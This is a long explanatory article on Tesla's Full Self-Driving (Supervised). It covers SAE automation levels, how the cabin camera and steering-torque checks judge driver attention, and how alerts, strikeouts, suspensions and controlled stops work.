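# How Tesla's Full Self-Driving monitors the driver and hands back control

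## What does Tesla's Full Self-Driving do, and what is left to the driver?

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Tesla driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates, brakes and follows a route to a chosen destination, on both city streets and highways. The driver has to stay behind the wheel, watch the road the whole time, and take over when the software gets something wrong.

A camera in the cabin tracks whether the driver is paying attention, and the car gives an attention alert if the driver keeps looking away. When the software can no longer steer, the car sounds a chime and shows a takeover request, a message telling the driver to resume control at once. But the software can also misread the road and carry on without warning, which is called a silent failure. The driver has to spot these errors by watching the road. Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of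 its US owner's manual, that in rare cases the car may not stop properly for a stop sign or a traffic light.

### The parts of the driving task

Engineers divide driving into parts so that they can state who does each one. The vocabulary usually comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. It covers what a driver does in real time to operate a car in traffic, but not deciding where to go or when.

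Driving includes steering and controlling speed. It also includes what engineers call object and event detection and response, such as seeing a shape at the kerb, recognising it as a cyclist, getting ready to react, and reacting. The third part is fallback, which means that somebody or something has to take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop if a sensor breaks or the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for.

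J3016 has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a human could drive). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The system reacts to some objects, but the driver must handle events it cannot recognise or respond to. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions. The person may look away but must respond to a takeover request, and the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. A few carmakers have sold Level 3 cars for limited stretches of motorway. A Level 4 system also handles the fallback when it cannot continue driving, so the person is a passenger and can sleep.

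| | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Staying within suitable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | System | Driver, with partial help from the system | Driver | Driver |
| Level 3 | System | System | Driver, on request or after an evident breakdown | System |
| Level 4 | System | System | System | System |

At Level 2, the driver must watch both the road and the system rather than wait for an alert. At Level 3, it is enough to be ready to respond to an alert. SAE International compares this readiness to the way people can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it beforehand.

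J3016's definition of a "system failure" excludes temporary lapses caused by the inherent limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. For example, if a Level 2 car does not recognise an odd-shaped obstacle because its software was never capable of doing so, that is not a system failure under the standard. The driver is there to handle what the feature cannot.

FSD is a Level 2 system, as TechSpot notes. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write that the car can carry out 100% of the driving task while the human supervises, and they use the industry's label "L2++". Neither description fits J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels. The standard has no fractional levels, and a system does not perform the whole driving task if the driver is responsible for catching what it misses. A level describes the role that the manufacturer designed for the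 human rather than how well the car drives, so FSD would still be Level 2 after a month of flawless commutes. SAE International holds that no set of road tests could establish a system's level.

### From camera images to steering

FSD uses cameras on the front, rear and sides of the car to detect what is around it. It has no lidar, the laser rangefinder that many robotaxis carry, and Tesla has stopped using radar too. Version 14 added a microphone input, which lets the system detect sirens.

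Older self-driving software ran separate programs in sequence. One found the objects in the sensor data, another predicted where they would move, another planned a path, and the last turned that path into steering and braking. Engineers could test and replace each program on its own. FSD now uses an "end-to-end" neural network, which takes in video and outputs driving actions, with all its parts trained together. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that such networks are usually trained in two stages. First, the network learns to copy recorded human driving. This teaches it to drive normally in common situations but leaves it weak in rare ones, because the recordings contain few of them. Developers then train it on difficult cases from the fleet and from simulation, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes and penalises bad ones.

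According to the paper, Tesla's network runs at about 36 cycles a second, or one every 28 milliseconds, far faster than any human reaction. The paper describes FSD as strong at close range but weaker at planning further ahead. FSD can prepare too late for a turn that requires several lane changes, and it sometimes misjudges which speed limit applies. The paper is mostly enthusiastic about the technology, which makes these criticisms more credible.

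Owners of Full Self-Driving (FSD) may have quite different software, depending on their car. Version 15 reached its first wave of customers on 21 November 2026, with a wider release due in December, according to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026). *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026) reports that the first build, 15.0.1, went only to newer Model Ys in the United States and Canada. Most drivers therefore still supervise version 14. Cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer began to receive version 14.3.9 in September. Cars with the older Hardware 3 got a reduced edition in July, "v14 Lite", which Tesla trained using the Hardware 4 version as a guide; the release notes appear in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.5.1* (2026), part of a public log of Tesla updates.

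The September update also added Automatic Collision Evasion, which reverses the usual handover from car to driver. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), it can switch FSD on during manual driving if the car detects that the driver is not paying attention to the road or may have turned FSD off by accident.

Tesla advertises a 25-fold improvement in version 15's rate of critical interventions, in which a human has to step in to prevent something serious. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gives no starting figure, so nobody outside Tesla can check the claim. Faisal relays an estimate from the trade site Electrek of roughly one critical intervention per 50,000 miles for the new version, which would imply about one per 2,000 miles before. Even if that estimate is right, the driver can't predict when an intervention will be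 needed.

### Autopilot, FSD Beta, FSD (Supervised) and the robotaxi

FSD grew out of Autopilot, Tesla's older set of features for keeping a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead on multi-lane roads with clear markings. Some owners have used versions of FSD since 2020, at first under the name FSD Beta, which extended the automation to city streets. Version 11, which Tesla began releasing in November 2022, was the first FSD Beta to run on a single software stack, according to Teslarati.

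Tesla then introduced the neural network in two steps. Version 12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in 2024, but only for driving on city streets, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024). Highway driving followed at the end of September, Fortune (2025) reported, so accounts that credit version 12 with replacing everything at once oversimplify slightly. By July 2024, Tesla was calling the product "FSD (Supervised)" in the notes. The driver's duties stayed the same when Tesla renamed Autopilot "Self-Driving" in the car's menus in 2026, a change recorded in S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

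Tesla's robotaxi service shares technology with FSD but is separate from it. It began as a pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat and remote staff who could watch and intervene. By July 2026 the service was running unsupervised in six cities in two states, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The cars were Model Ys with the same Hardware 4 computer that customers have, plus extra communications equipment.

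Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says that version 15 runs in the robotaxis as well as in customers' cars. *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026) warns that private cars still need a driver and points out that the release notes do not mention autonomous driving. The owner of a private Tesla must therefore catch the system's errors, whereas a robotaxi passenger has no part in the driving.

### Who decides where it is safe to use

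Tesla also chooses where its robotaxis operate, but with FSD that choice is largely the driver's. It involves the system's operating domain (the "operational design domain" in J3016), which is the roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A domain can be very narrow. One example in the standard is a system designed for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

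Level 3 and Level 4 systems have to monitor the limits of their domain and prevent use outside them. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane lines. It can cross a short faded stretch using a map or the car in front, but if the lines stay missing, it prompts the human to take over. Under J3016, Level 2 systems don't have to monitor or enforce these limits.

The US manual allows FSD on "any type of roadway", while the Dutch-market edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* allows it on "most roadways". According to the text on the car's screen, reproduced by Teslascope, FSD can drive "almost anywhere" under supervision but "does not make your vehicle autonomous". The car enforces some limits. In the United States a driver can start FSD only below 85 mph (about 140 km/h), a blocked camera can make it unavailable, and the Dutch-market version will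 not run with the headlights off.

Those limits are little help in judging whether a particular road suits FSD. Tesla lists narrow roads with oncoming cars, construction zones and complex intersections as places where the driver may have to intervene. FSD is available in all of them, so being able to turn it on is no evidence that the conditions are suitable. The driver has to make that judgement. Tesla warns that FSD's behaviour "may appear inconsistent" to the driver and tells people never to predict whether it will stop at an intersection. A driver therefore has little reason to relax at a junction just because FSD has handled it well before.

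A system that did not work on difficult streets would be of little use in a city, and extensive help that needs supervision may be more useful to a driver than full automation on a few miles of motorway. J3016 does not rank its levels of automation by merit. But FSD can cover such a wide range of conditions only if the driver keeps judging them as they change.

### One trip, from driveway to city street

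Before setting off, the driver should make sure the cameras are clean and the maps are up to date. The manual rules out using FSD with a bicycle rack or trailer on the back of the car, although version 15 adds a mode for bike racks. Drivers with the Dutch-market version must also watch a tutorial and pass a short quiz before first using it.

To start FSD, the driver enters the destination, touches a button on the screen and, by default, presses the brake briefly to confirm. FSD will not start from Park if a door is open, the seat belt is unbuckled or a charging cable is attached. Once started, it selects Drive or Reverse and pulls out. The driver has to watch for anything crossing behind or beside the car, such as a child on the pavement, just as when backing out by hand.

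On the residential street, another car reverses out of a driveway and stops halfway into the lane. FSD should slow or stop, then steer around it if there is room. The driver checks that there is room and that nobody is coming the other way.

FSD follows the ramp onto the highway, keeps its distance from the car ahead and changes lanes without the driver's approval. A speed profile determines how fast and how assertively it drives. In the US version, the profiles range from "Sloth", which stays under the limit, to "Mad Max". The driver watches the mirrors and the speed, and remains responsible for how fast the car goes. A US driver can stop a lane change by canceling the turn signal. The Dutch-market manual warns that this may not work and tells drivers to use the steering wheel.

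Exits need particular attention from the driver. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has used FSD for about half of his driving over 16 months. He told the San Francisco Chronicle that the car sometimes moves into the exit lane later than he would. He supervises by watching what the car does, scanning for anything strange and working out how he would react, so he still does most of the mental work of driving while the car steers.

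The driver has to make checks more often in the city. FSD handles traffic lights, stop signs, turns and pedestrians, but Tesla leaves the driver to decide whether to stop or continue at each intersection, so the driver has to watch the street. The screen's moving picture of nearby cars, people and kerbs is not a reliable guide to what the software has seen, because it may omit things that FSD is taking into account.

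The car sometimes detects people the driver misses. Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco, said his Model Y stopped for two pedestrians in the road whom he had not noticed. The stop reflects well on the software, but Hashimi was supposed to be supervising it, and he could not have corrected the car if it had missed them too.

A driver who needs to step in can switch FSD off by pressing the brake or turning the wheel. Pressing the accelerator is riskier because, according to the Dutch-market manual, FSD may not brake for obstacles while the pedal is pressed, even though the car still appears to be driving itself. Tesla nevertheless suggests a light press to help a car that hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light.

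At the destination, FSD looks for a parking space, and the US version pulls over if it finds none. The driver checks that the space is legal and clear, and may have to take over to choose a different one. Nedelea reports that when the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt tried version 15, tapping another space on the screen did nothing. Merritt had to take over, select the space and switch FSD back on before the car would park there.

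## How does the car judge whether the driver is paying attention?

FSD can drive for long stretches without driver input, so a driver who is supervising well and one who has stopped watching may both sit still for ten minutes. Tesla uses two signals to tell them apart. Steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel, shows whether a hand is pulling on it, and video from a cabin camera shows roughly where the driver is looking. Tesla relied on torque alone in the early years of Autopilot, but in cars with a cabin camera, torque is now mainly a backup.

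### Steering torque

FSD turns the steering wheel as it drives, and a hand resting on the wheel slightly resists that movement. According to Tesla's manual for older Model S cars, the system detects hands from this resistance, or from a turn of the wheel too light to switch FSD off. Using the turn signal, the drive stalk or a button on the wheel also counts. If the driver does none of these after a reminder, the display flashes and eventually chimes.

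The system measures turning force (torque) on the wheel rather than touch, so two hands resting evenly on opposite sides can cancel each other out and register as no hands. Attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel could therefore still get reminders, a flaw Cristovao described in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y* when the camera checks began in 2021. Cristovao put the interval between torque checks at around 30 to 60 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 0.9 to 1.9 km.

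Drivers can also fool the system with devices that imitate the pull of a hand. Even a torque reading from a real hand doesn't show where the driver is looking, so a driver can pass the check while holding the wheel with one hand and reading messages on a phone in the other.

### What the cabin camera adds

The camera sits in the rear-view mirror, according to *About Self-Driving*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual. Tesla first used it to monitor drivers in 2021, initially in US cars without radar, and kept the torque check. In the release note, Tesla said little more than that the camera could detect inattentiveness and trigger an alert.

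Cristovao reported that a software researcher known as Green, who examines Tesla's code, found that the software checked whether the driver was facing down or to the side, tracked eye movement, and checked for sunglasses and how clear the camera's view was. The software gave each of these attributes a probability, and the car could respond when an inattentive behaviour was probable enough. At first it seemed to issue alerts only when the driver was using a phone and not looking at the road.

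The camera is now the main check whenever FSD is on, and the driver cannot turn it off. A green indicator on the screen shows that it is working. Tesla also uses the camera to look for the driver's hands and arms and for handheld devices. The Dutch-market manual defines attentiveness as keeping eyes on the road and hands available to take over. In what Tesla calls "hands-ready mode", the driver may let go of the wheel but must not hold anything else. The manual isn't quite consistent, since it also says the alert appears when the driver doesn't have at least one hand ready, which leaves it unclear whether the driver may hold a coffee in the other.

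Tesla says the cabin camera does not use facial recognition for its distraction and drowsiness warnings, though other features may use it in the future. *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD* (Jadhav, 2026) reports code for a possible check that would stop FSD from starting if the person in the driver's seat did not match an approved driver. That check would not determine whether the driver was watching the road.

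### From an image to an attention alert

Tesla has not explained how its software turns video into a judgement about attention. The steps below are based on technical literature about how camera-based monitoring generally works. Tesla may combine several of them in one neural network.

The software finds the face in each video frame, then locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the eyelids, the nose and the mouth. It estimates head pose from how these points shift, and how the distances between them appear to shorten, as the head moves. Head pose consists of three angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nodding up or down) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder).

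Head pose alone can give a rough indication of whether the driver is paying attention. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) describes an experimental system from the University of Leeds that uses the three angles to classify the head as facing the road or not. But people can move their eyes without moving their heads. To estimate gaze, software also measures where the pupil sits within the eye, which gives the eye's direction relative to the head. Adding this to the head's direction gives the gaze direction relative to the car. If the head is turned 20 degrees to the right and the eyes point another 10 degrees to the right, the driver is looking about 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead.

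The software then has to decide whether that direction counts as the road. It has to allow for more than looking straight ahead, because a driver who checks the mirrors or looks into a side street before a turn is supervising properly. A phone in the lap is easy to distinguish from the road, but a phone held at the top of the steering wheel is much closer to it, so a small error in the gaze estimate can make the software mistake one for the other.

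Next, the software adds up the time the driver spends looking away. A system can count all the time the driver's eyes are off the road within a set period, such as the previous ten or thirty seconds. This catches repeated short glances that a timer would miss if it reset whenever the eyes returned to the road. With a three-second limit, for example, a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for two seconds and then glances up for half a second would never reach the limit, despite looking away 80% of the time.

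Finally, the software issues an attention alert if the total exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more distraction but also interrupts drivers who are adjusting the temperature. The choice of threshold is separate from the accuracy of the tracking, so a carmaker can measure gaze very precisely and still allow the driver to look away for a long time.

### A four-second look at a phone

At 70 mph, a driver who looks down at a phone for four seconds travels about 125 metres without seeing the road.

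Suppose the camera records 30 frames a second, the rate used in the Leeds system, and the alert threshold is three seconds. Both figures are illustrative, since Tesla's manual gives neither. As the driver's head tips forward, its pitch angle changes and the pupils drop. Within a few frames the software classifies the gaze as off the road, and each further frame adds a thirtieth of a second to the total. The total reaches three seconds after 90 frames, when the car has gone 94 metres. The alert then appears, and the car covers the full 125 metres by the time the driver has taken another second to react and look up.

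With a five-second threshold, the same glance would produce no alert. A separate phone detector could respond sooner, because it would not need to wait for the gaze timer. Tesla says the screen shows a reminder if the camera detects a handheld device, but does not say how quickly it appears.

Informal tests suggest that Tesla's limits can be far longer than three seconds. In Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* (2026), a tester using the "Hurry" speed profile scrolled through music on the car's screen for about 31 seconds before the first alert. The tester had earlier scrolled on a phone for about 80 seconds in the calmer "Standard" profile without getting an alert. At 70 mph, a car would travel almost 1 km in the first case and about 2.5 km in the second. Alerts came sooner in "Mad Max", the most aggressive profile, and the tester concluded that Tesla adjusts the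 monitoring to the profile.

One person ran these few trials and may have glanced up often enough to reset a timer, so the results don't establish a threshold. Still, 80 seconds with a phone is hard to reconcile with the manual's statement about handheld devices. The tester was broadly pleased with the monitoring but thought it should be stricter about phones in every profile.

### Detecting drowsiness

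A drowsy driver may face the road the whole time, so software has to detect drowsiness from other signs. The most direct is eyelid closure. The software divides the gap between the upper and lower eyelids by the width of the eye, so the result does not depend on how close the driver sits to the camera. This ratio falls towards zero when the eye shuts.

How long and how often the eyes close matters more than any single closure, since everyone blinks. A widely used measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time, often over a minute, in which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. In one minute, fifteen blinks of 0.2 seconds each add up to three seconds, or 5%, while twenty slow closures of 0.6 seconds each add up to twelve seconds, or 20%. Rezaei and Azarmi list yawning as another common indicator.

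Tesla's software apparently uses similar signs. The Driven's *Tesla to keep an eye on sleepy drivers* (2023) reported Green's finding that the software counted recent yawns and blinks, timed the blinks, and checked whether the driver was leaning. Electrek later found the resulting feature, Driver Drowsiness Warning, in the European manual, where Tesla said the feature combined the driver's "facial characteristics" with driving behaviour. Tesla has not said how much weight it gives each sign.

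Tesla's drowsiness warning does not cover FSD. According to *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, it works above 65 km/h after at least ten minutes of driving, and only when the self-driving features are off. Drowsiness is harder to detect with FSD on because the car's path no longer reflects the driver's steering, so a tired person's drifting and late corrections disappear. Only the driver's face and body are left as evidence. FSD's attention monitoring continues, and a driver whose eyes stay shut ought to trigger it, but the FSD manual does not mention eyelids or drowsiness.

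Some Teslas display the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. This is rather odd, because a driver who follows the suggestion leaves the conditions in which the drowsiness warning operates. In 2025, Tanya Topka, head of defect investigations at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, objected to Tesla offering FSD to drivers it presumed were drowsy, because a drowsy person may be unable to supervise continuously.

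Much of this account depends on people outside Tesla. The table separates Tesla's own statements from the rest.

| Part of the estimate | Tesla's manuals and release notes | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | The camera tracks eye gaze | General methods in the technical literature |
| Head position | No method given | Green's findings in the code; head angles in the Leeds system |
| Hands and phones | The camera looks for hands, arms and handheld devices | Hand and object detectors in the Leeds system |
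| Drowsiness | Facial characteristics and driving behaviour, with FSD off | Green's report of yawn and blink counts; PERCLOS in the literature |
| Time before an alert | The driver "repeatedly looks away"; no number of seconds | Teslarati's informal timings |

### When the camera has a poor view

Every later step depends on finding the eyes and face, so anything that hides them makes the result less reliable. In the dark, an ordinary camera's image is noisy, and the pupil may blend into the iris. Tesla uses infrared lamps, which light the face without dazzling the driver. Strong or rapidly changing light can also leave half the face overexposed and the other half in shadow.

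Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* lists many things that can make it harder for the camera to monitor the driver, including sunrise, sunset, tunnels, a dirty camera, blocked infrared lamps, glasses, hats, scarves, masks, cosmetics and extreme seating positions. Tesla also warns that the feature may work less well for people with monocular vision or prosthetics. The list applies to a warning for drivers who are not using FSD, but FSD uses the same camera, so items such as scarves can block its view of the face too.

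Dark sunglasses can hide the pupils, and some also block infrared light. Tesla says that monitoring continues when the driver wears sunglasses because the camera does not need to see the eyes fully. The software presumably then relies more on head pose, although Tesla does not say so. A driver in sunglasses who lowers only their eyes would be much harder to catch.

If the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the car goes back to measuring torque on the steering wheel and periodically displays a message telling the driver to apply slight force to it. The manual does not cover cases where only the face is hidden, but Tesla's July 2024 release notes listed torque as the main check in those cases too. Torque gives some evidence that a hand is on the wheel, but none about where the driver is looking.

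### Cars without camera monitoring

Some older cars that run FSD rely on steering-wheel torque the whole time. In the older Model S manual, Tesla does not mention a cabin camera under driver attentiveness. It requires hands on the wheel at all times, a stricter rule than for cars that use the camera. Tesla also prohibits handheld devices, but a torque check can't detect them, and these cars have almost no way to check where the driver is looking.

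A car with a cabin camera does not necessarily use it to check whether the driver is paying attention. In August 2026, Tesla recalled 2.74 million Model 3 and Model Y cars built in China to add in-cabin driver monitoring (Hilotin, 2026, *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*). Five years earlier, Cristovao had already written that all cars of these two models had a cabin camera.

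### Changes from 2024 to 2026

In 2023, Tesla still checked attention mainly by measuring torque on the steering wheel. In June 2024, FSD version 12.4.1 made the cabin camera the main monitor when it had a clear and continuous view of the driver's eyes, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.5* (2024). If sunglasses or a low hat brim blocked that view, the car again used both torque and camera checks. Drivers whose eyes were visible no longer had to keep tugging on the wheel, but Tesla still told them in the same notes to keep their hands on it.

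Tesla revised the conditions within weeks. Version 12.4.2 also required the driver's arms to be visible for camera-only monitoring, and otherwise relied mainly on torque, according to Tessie's *Version 2024.15.10* (2024). Version 12.5.1, released at the end of July, allowed camera-only monitoring of drivers wearing sunglasses, according to Tesla North's *2024.20.15 Release Notes* (2024), although sunglasses had ruled it out less than two months earlier.

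Tesla took longer to change its written rule about hands. An older Cybertruck manual describes FSD as "a hands-on feature". In the 2025 message about drowsiness, Topka noted that Tesla's manuals still required hands on the wheel, and asked whether the company stood by that. The current Model Y manual no longer generally requires hands on the wheel. Under its instructions, drivers must remain attentive and ready to take over, but they need to apply force to the wheel only when the camera cannot make out their hands and arms.

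Tesla also became more tolerant of drivers who looked away. In 2025, owners noticed that version 13.2.9 reacted less to brief glances, a change missing from the release notes. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, called the update "much needed", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. A fair argument for the change is that drivers have to glance at the screen to check their speed, and if the car alerts them every time, they may learn to ignore it. But Topka also quoted a public statement from August 2025 that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention". That is a much bigger claim, because the need for attention depends on how often FSD makes mistakes that a human has to correct, not on how often the car issues alerts.

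Reports of looser monitoring returned in May 2026 with version 14.3.3. Drivers said they got fewer alerts, especially in the Standard profile, and Elon Musk presented this as an improvement, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD Now Nags Less, And That Has Safety Critics Worried*. Then, in early June, Tesla said in its release notes for the same version that monitoring was more sensitive, with "better eye gaze tracking", better handling of eyewear and higher accuracy in changing light.

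Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026) reports Tesla's reply that the improvement in the June notes had shipped in an earlier update and only the description was new. By that account, the improvement was not a correction made after complaints about the May release. Teslarati dates it to the first release of version 14.3.3 in May. If so, the better tracking was probably already running when Teslarati's tester scrolled on a phone for 80 seconds without an alert. Both reports can be true, since the system could track the driver more accurately and still allow more time before an alert. Tesla's note included no error rates, so it doesn't show how much the tracking improved.

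Neither Nedelea nor Faisal mentions a change to driver monitoring in their accounts of version 15.

### Looking at the road and understanding it

Even a perfect gaze tracker would measure only where the eyes point, and a driver can stare through the windscreen while thinking about work. The Berkeley researcher Scott Moura works out how to react while FSD drives, but no cabin camera can directly observe whether a driver is doing that.

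Rezaei and Azarmi argue that eye tracking alone may miss important parts of a driver's readiness to take over. Their system uses three cameras, aimed from the front, the side and over the shoulder, to follow the driver's head, hands and body through a sequence of frames. It classifies the driver as "ready" or "not ready", and its accuracy reached 95.8% on data from a driving simulator.

That is a good result, but the system still infers readiness from posture and movement, and it was designed for takeover requests in Level 3 cars. Rezaei and Azarmi found that people turning back from another activity typically needed about 1.6 seconds or more to adjust their posture, scan the scene and take hold of the wheel. After the four-second look at a phone, a car at 70 mph would travel another 50 metres in those 1.6 seconds, while a gaze tracker could already classify the driver as attentive.

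With FSD, there may be no request to prompt that scan. A driver may look straight at a cyclist and wrongly assume that the software has detected the cyclist too, and the camera would still register the driver's eyes as on the road.

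## What happens when the driver stops paying attention?

If the driver looks away too often, the car displays a reminder. If the driver keeps ignoring reminders, the warnings get stronger, and then FSD becomes unavailable for the rest of the drive. If the driver still doesn't steer, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. Drivers who repeatedly let this happen lose FSD for a week.

### From the first reminder to a stop

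Cars with a cabin camera first display the message "Please pay attention to the road", as worded in Tesla's US manual, and clear it once the driver looks up. When the car falls back on steering torque, it displays a request for slight force on the wheel instead.

A driver who repeatedly ignores these prompts gets "a series of escalating warnings". Tesla doesn't list them, but its definition of a strikeout includes several audio and visual warnings, so sound must start before FSD shuts off. Tesla says that in older Model S cars without camera monitoring, a chime follows the flashing display. According to Tesla's 2024 release notes, reproduced by the tracking site Not a Tesla App, the warnings escalate with the "nature and frequency" of the inattention. Looking up may therefore clear the message without resetting the escalation.

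If the driver doesn't respond to the warnings, FSD switches off for the rest of the drive. The US display shows "Autopilot Strikeout", while Tesla says the Dutch-market version displays an instruction to hold the steering wheel and drive manually. If the driver doesn't take over, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on the hazard lights and slows to a complete stop.

Tesla doesn't publish how long a driver can look away, how far apart the warnings come, or how soon the car begins to slow. The first reminder can apparently take a long time to appear, since the tester scrolled on a phone for 80 seconds without an alert. Tesla can change that wait with any software update.

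Even if the warnings escalate fairly quickly, the car covers a lot of road before it stops. Suppose a car at 70 mph takes 20 seconds to get from the first reminder to the start of braking, then slows gently, by 2 metres per second every second. It would travel about 630 metres during the warnings and another 245 metres while stopping. The 20 seconds and the braking rate are invented for illustration, and Tesla's figures could be better or worse.

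In November 2026, police in Ottawa stopped a Model Y driver and charged them 490 Canadian dollars for sleeping at the wheel. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reports that the officer saw the driver with closed eyes and no hands on the wheel. The car was evidently still moving, so the warnings had either not started or not finished.

### Where the car stops

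The manual also doesn't specify whether the car stops in its lane or pulls over. FSD can pull over, since the US version does so at a destination with no parking space, but Tesla promises only "a complete stop" for an unresponsive driver.

In an older test of Autopilot described by Gizmodo Australia, a Tesla with an unresponsive driver twice stopped in its lane, although it could easily have pulled onto the grass shoulder. The testers had avoided highways because stopping in live traffic is dangerous, but the car's owner later reported the same result on a highway with a paved shoulder. A driver asleep in a stopped car would face that danger, as would people in the cars coming up behind. Autopilot could do much less than FSD can now, so this is weak evidence about current cars.

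### Attention alerts and takeover requests

An attention alert means that the driver isn't paying enough attention. FSD can still drive, and looking back at the road is usually enough to clear the message. A takeover request means that the car has a problem that looking at the road won't fix, so the driver has to steer. The takeover message is "Take over immediately" in the US manual and "Self-Driving is Aborting" in the Dutch-market manual.

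A driver who ignores enough attention warnings has to resume manual driving, as does one who gets a "Take over immediately" alert. When the driver is inattentive, the car can hold its lane while the warnings get louder. When the steering function itself has reached a limit, there may be no time for that. The worst case is a driver who is asleep when this happens. Tesla says the car responds to ignored attention warnings with a chime, hazard lights and a gradual stop, but the manual describes no equivalent response to an ignored "Take over immediately" alert.

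A driver who brakes or steers to correct FSD gets no strikeout, however often it happens, because Tesla expects drivers to intervene. Drivers can therefore take over without risking their access to FSD.

### Strikeouts and suspension

A driver receives a strikeout when FSD switches off for the rest of a drive after several warnings for inattentiveness, so five strikeouts should take at least five drives. One reminder after a long glance at the screen doesn't count as a strikeout.

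| | Strikeouts before suspension | Length of suspension | Time without another strikeout before one expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current manuals, cars with camera monitoring | 5 | One week | 3.5 days |
| Current manual, older Model S using steering torque | 3 | One week | 3.5 days |
| 2024 release notes, FSD version 12.4.2 | 5 | About one week | 7 days |

Tesla doesn't explain why cars without camera monitoring get fewer chances. The company may want to act sooner because a torque sensor detects so little.

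The shorter expiry time makes the current rule considerably more lenient than the 2024 one. Under the old rule, a driver who got a strikeout every four days would be suspended on day 16, at the fifth strikeout, because none of the earlier ones would have expired. Under the current rule, each strikeout expires before the next, so the same driver could get about 90 a year and never be suspended.

Tesla counts strikeouts per car, so a spouse's or teenage child's strikeouts add to the owner's total. The touchscreen shows how many remain. During a suspension, the car also loses Autosteer, Tesla's older lane-keeping feature, and, according to the US manual, automatic parking. It keeps cruise control and active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. If people use devices to defeat the monitoring, Tesla may permanently disable FSD on the car and ban them from using it again.

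NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla about Autopilot, describes a strikeout as the result of three "strikes". An escalated alert or frequent warnings could lead to a strike, though other factors might also be necessary. The current manuals mention only strikeouts, so it is unclear whether FSD still counts strikes.

Tesla introduced the one-week suspension for Autopilot as part of a recall in December 2023. In the letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the reasoning and test results behind the suspension, and whether it had predicted how many crashes the suspension would prevent. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between when warnings began before and after the recall.

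### Switching off, carrying on or stopping

Suspending access to FSD may deter inattention on future drives, but it doesn't help a driver who is already asleep. Turning FSD off during the drive is a sensible penalty for someone texting, who can look up and steer, but if the driver is asleep, it hands control to someone who can't steer.

An immediate shut-off would be the harshest response to inattention. If all steering assistance stopped at 70 mph, a car angled one degree towards a lane line 0.9 metres from its side would reach the line in about 1.6 seconds. Few people could wake up, understand what was happening and correct the steering in that time.

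If the car keeps driving and sounds louder warnings, the driver has more time to wake up while the car stays in its lane. But at 70 mph, the car travels nearly a kilometre unsupervised in every extra half-minute, and FSD may encounter something it can't handle. A driver who is awake and willing to put up with the noise could also use the system without supervising it.

A controlled stop limits that exposure. Teslarati describes an older case in Norway, where a 24-year-old passed out in a Model S with Autopilot on. The car stayed in its lane and stopped after detecting that the driver was unresponsive. If Autopilot had shut off immediately, the car could easily have crashed. The drawback of a controlled stop is that it can leave the car stationary in the road, so it matters a lot whether FSD can reach the shoulder first.

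Tesla combines these approaches. The warnings get louder while FSD drives, then the car withdraws FSD for the rest of the trip and comes to a stop if the driver is unresponsive. The manual's word "disables" can't be quite literal, since some part of the system must still control the car as it slows. Tesla doesn't specify how much steering continues. For a sleeping driver, this is still much better than the car giving up control immediately. The main thing missing is a commitment to move the car out of traffic.

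With Automatic Collision Evasion, Tesla does the reverse, switching FSD on when a manual driver is "heavily distracted", according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*. This makes some sense, because in the next few seconds almost any competent steering is better than none, and any penalty for inattention can come later.

The feature is mainly meant to steer around a collision that braking alone may not prevent. Tesla's description, quoted by Notebookcheck, says it activates FSD to try to keep the car safe "and then continue driving". It works only on divided highways, below 85 mph and with no pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026) relays a report that pressing the brake during the manoeuvre slows the car further but doesn't cancel the manoeuvre. To cancel it, the driver has to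 steer firmly against the car, which is awkward for people used to switching FSD off with the brake.

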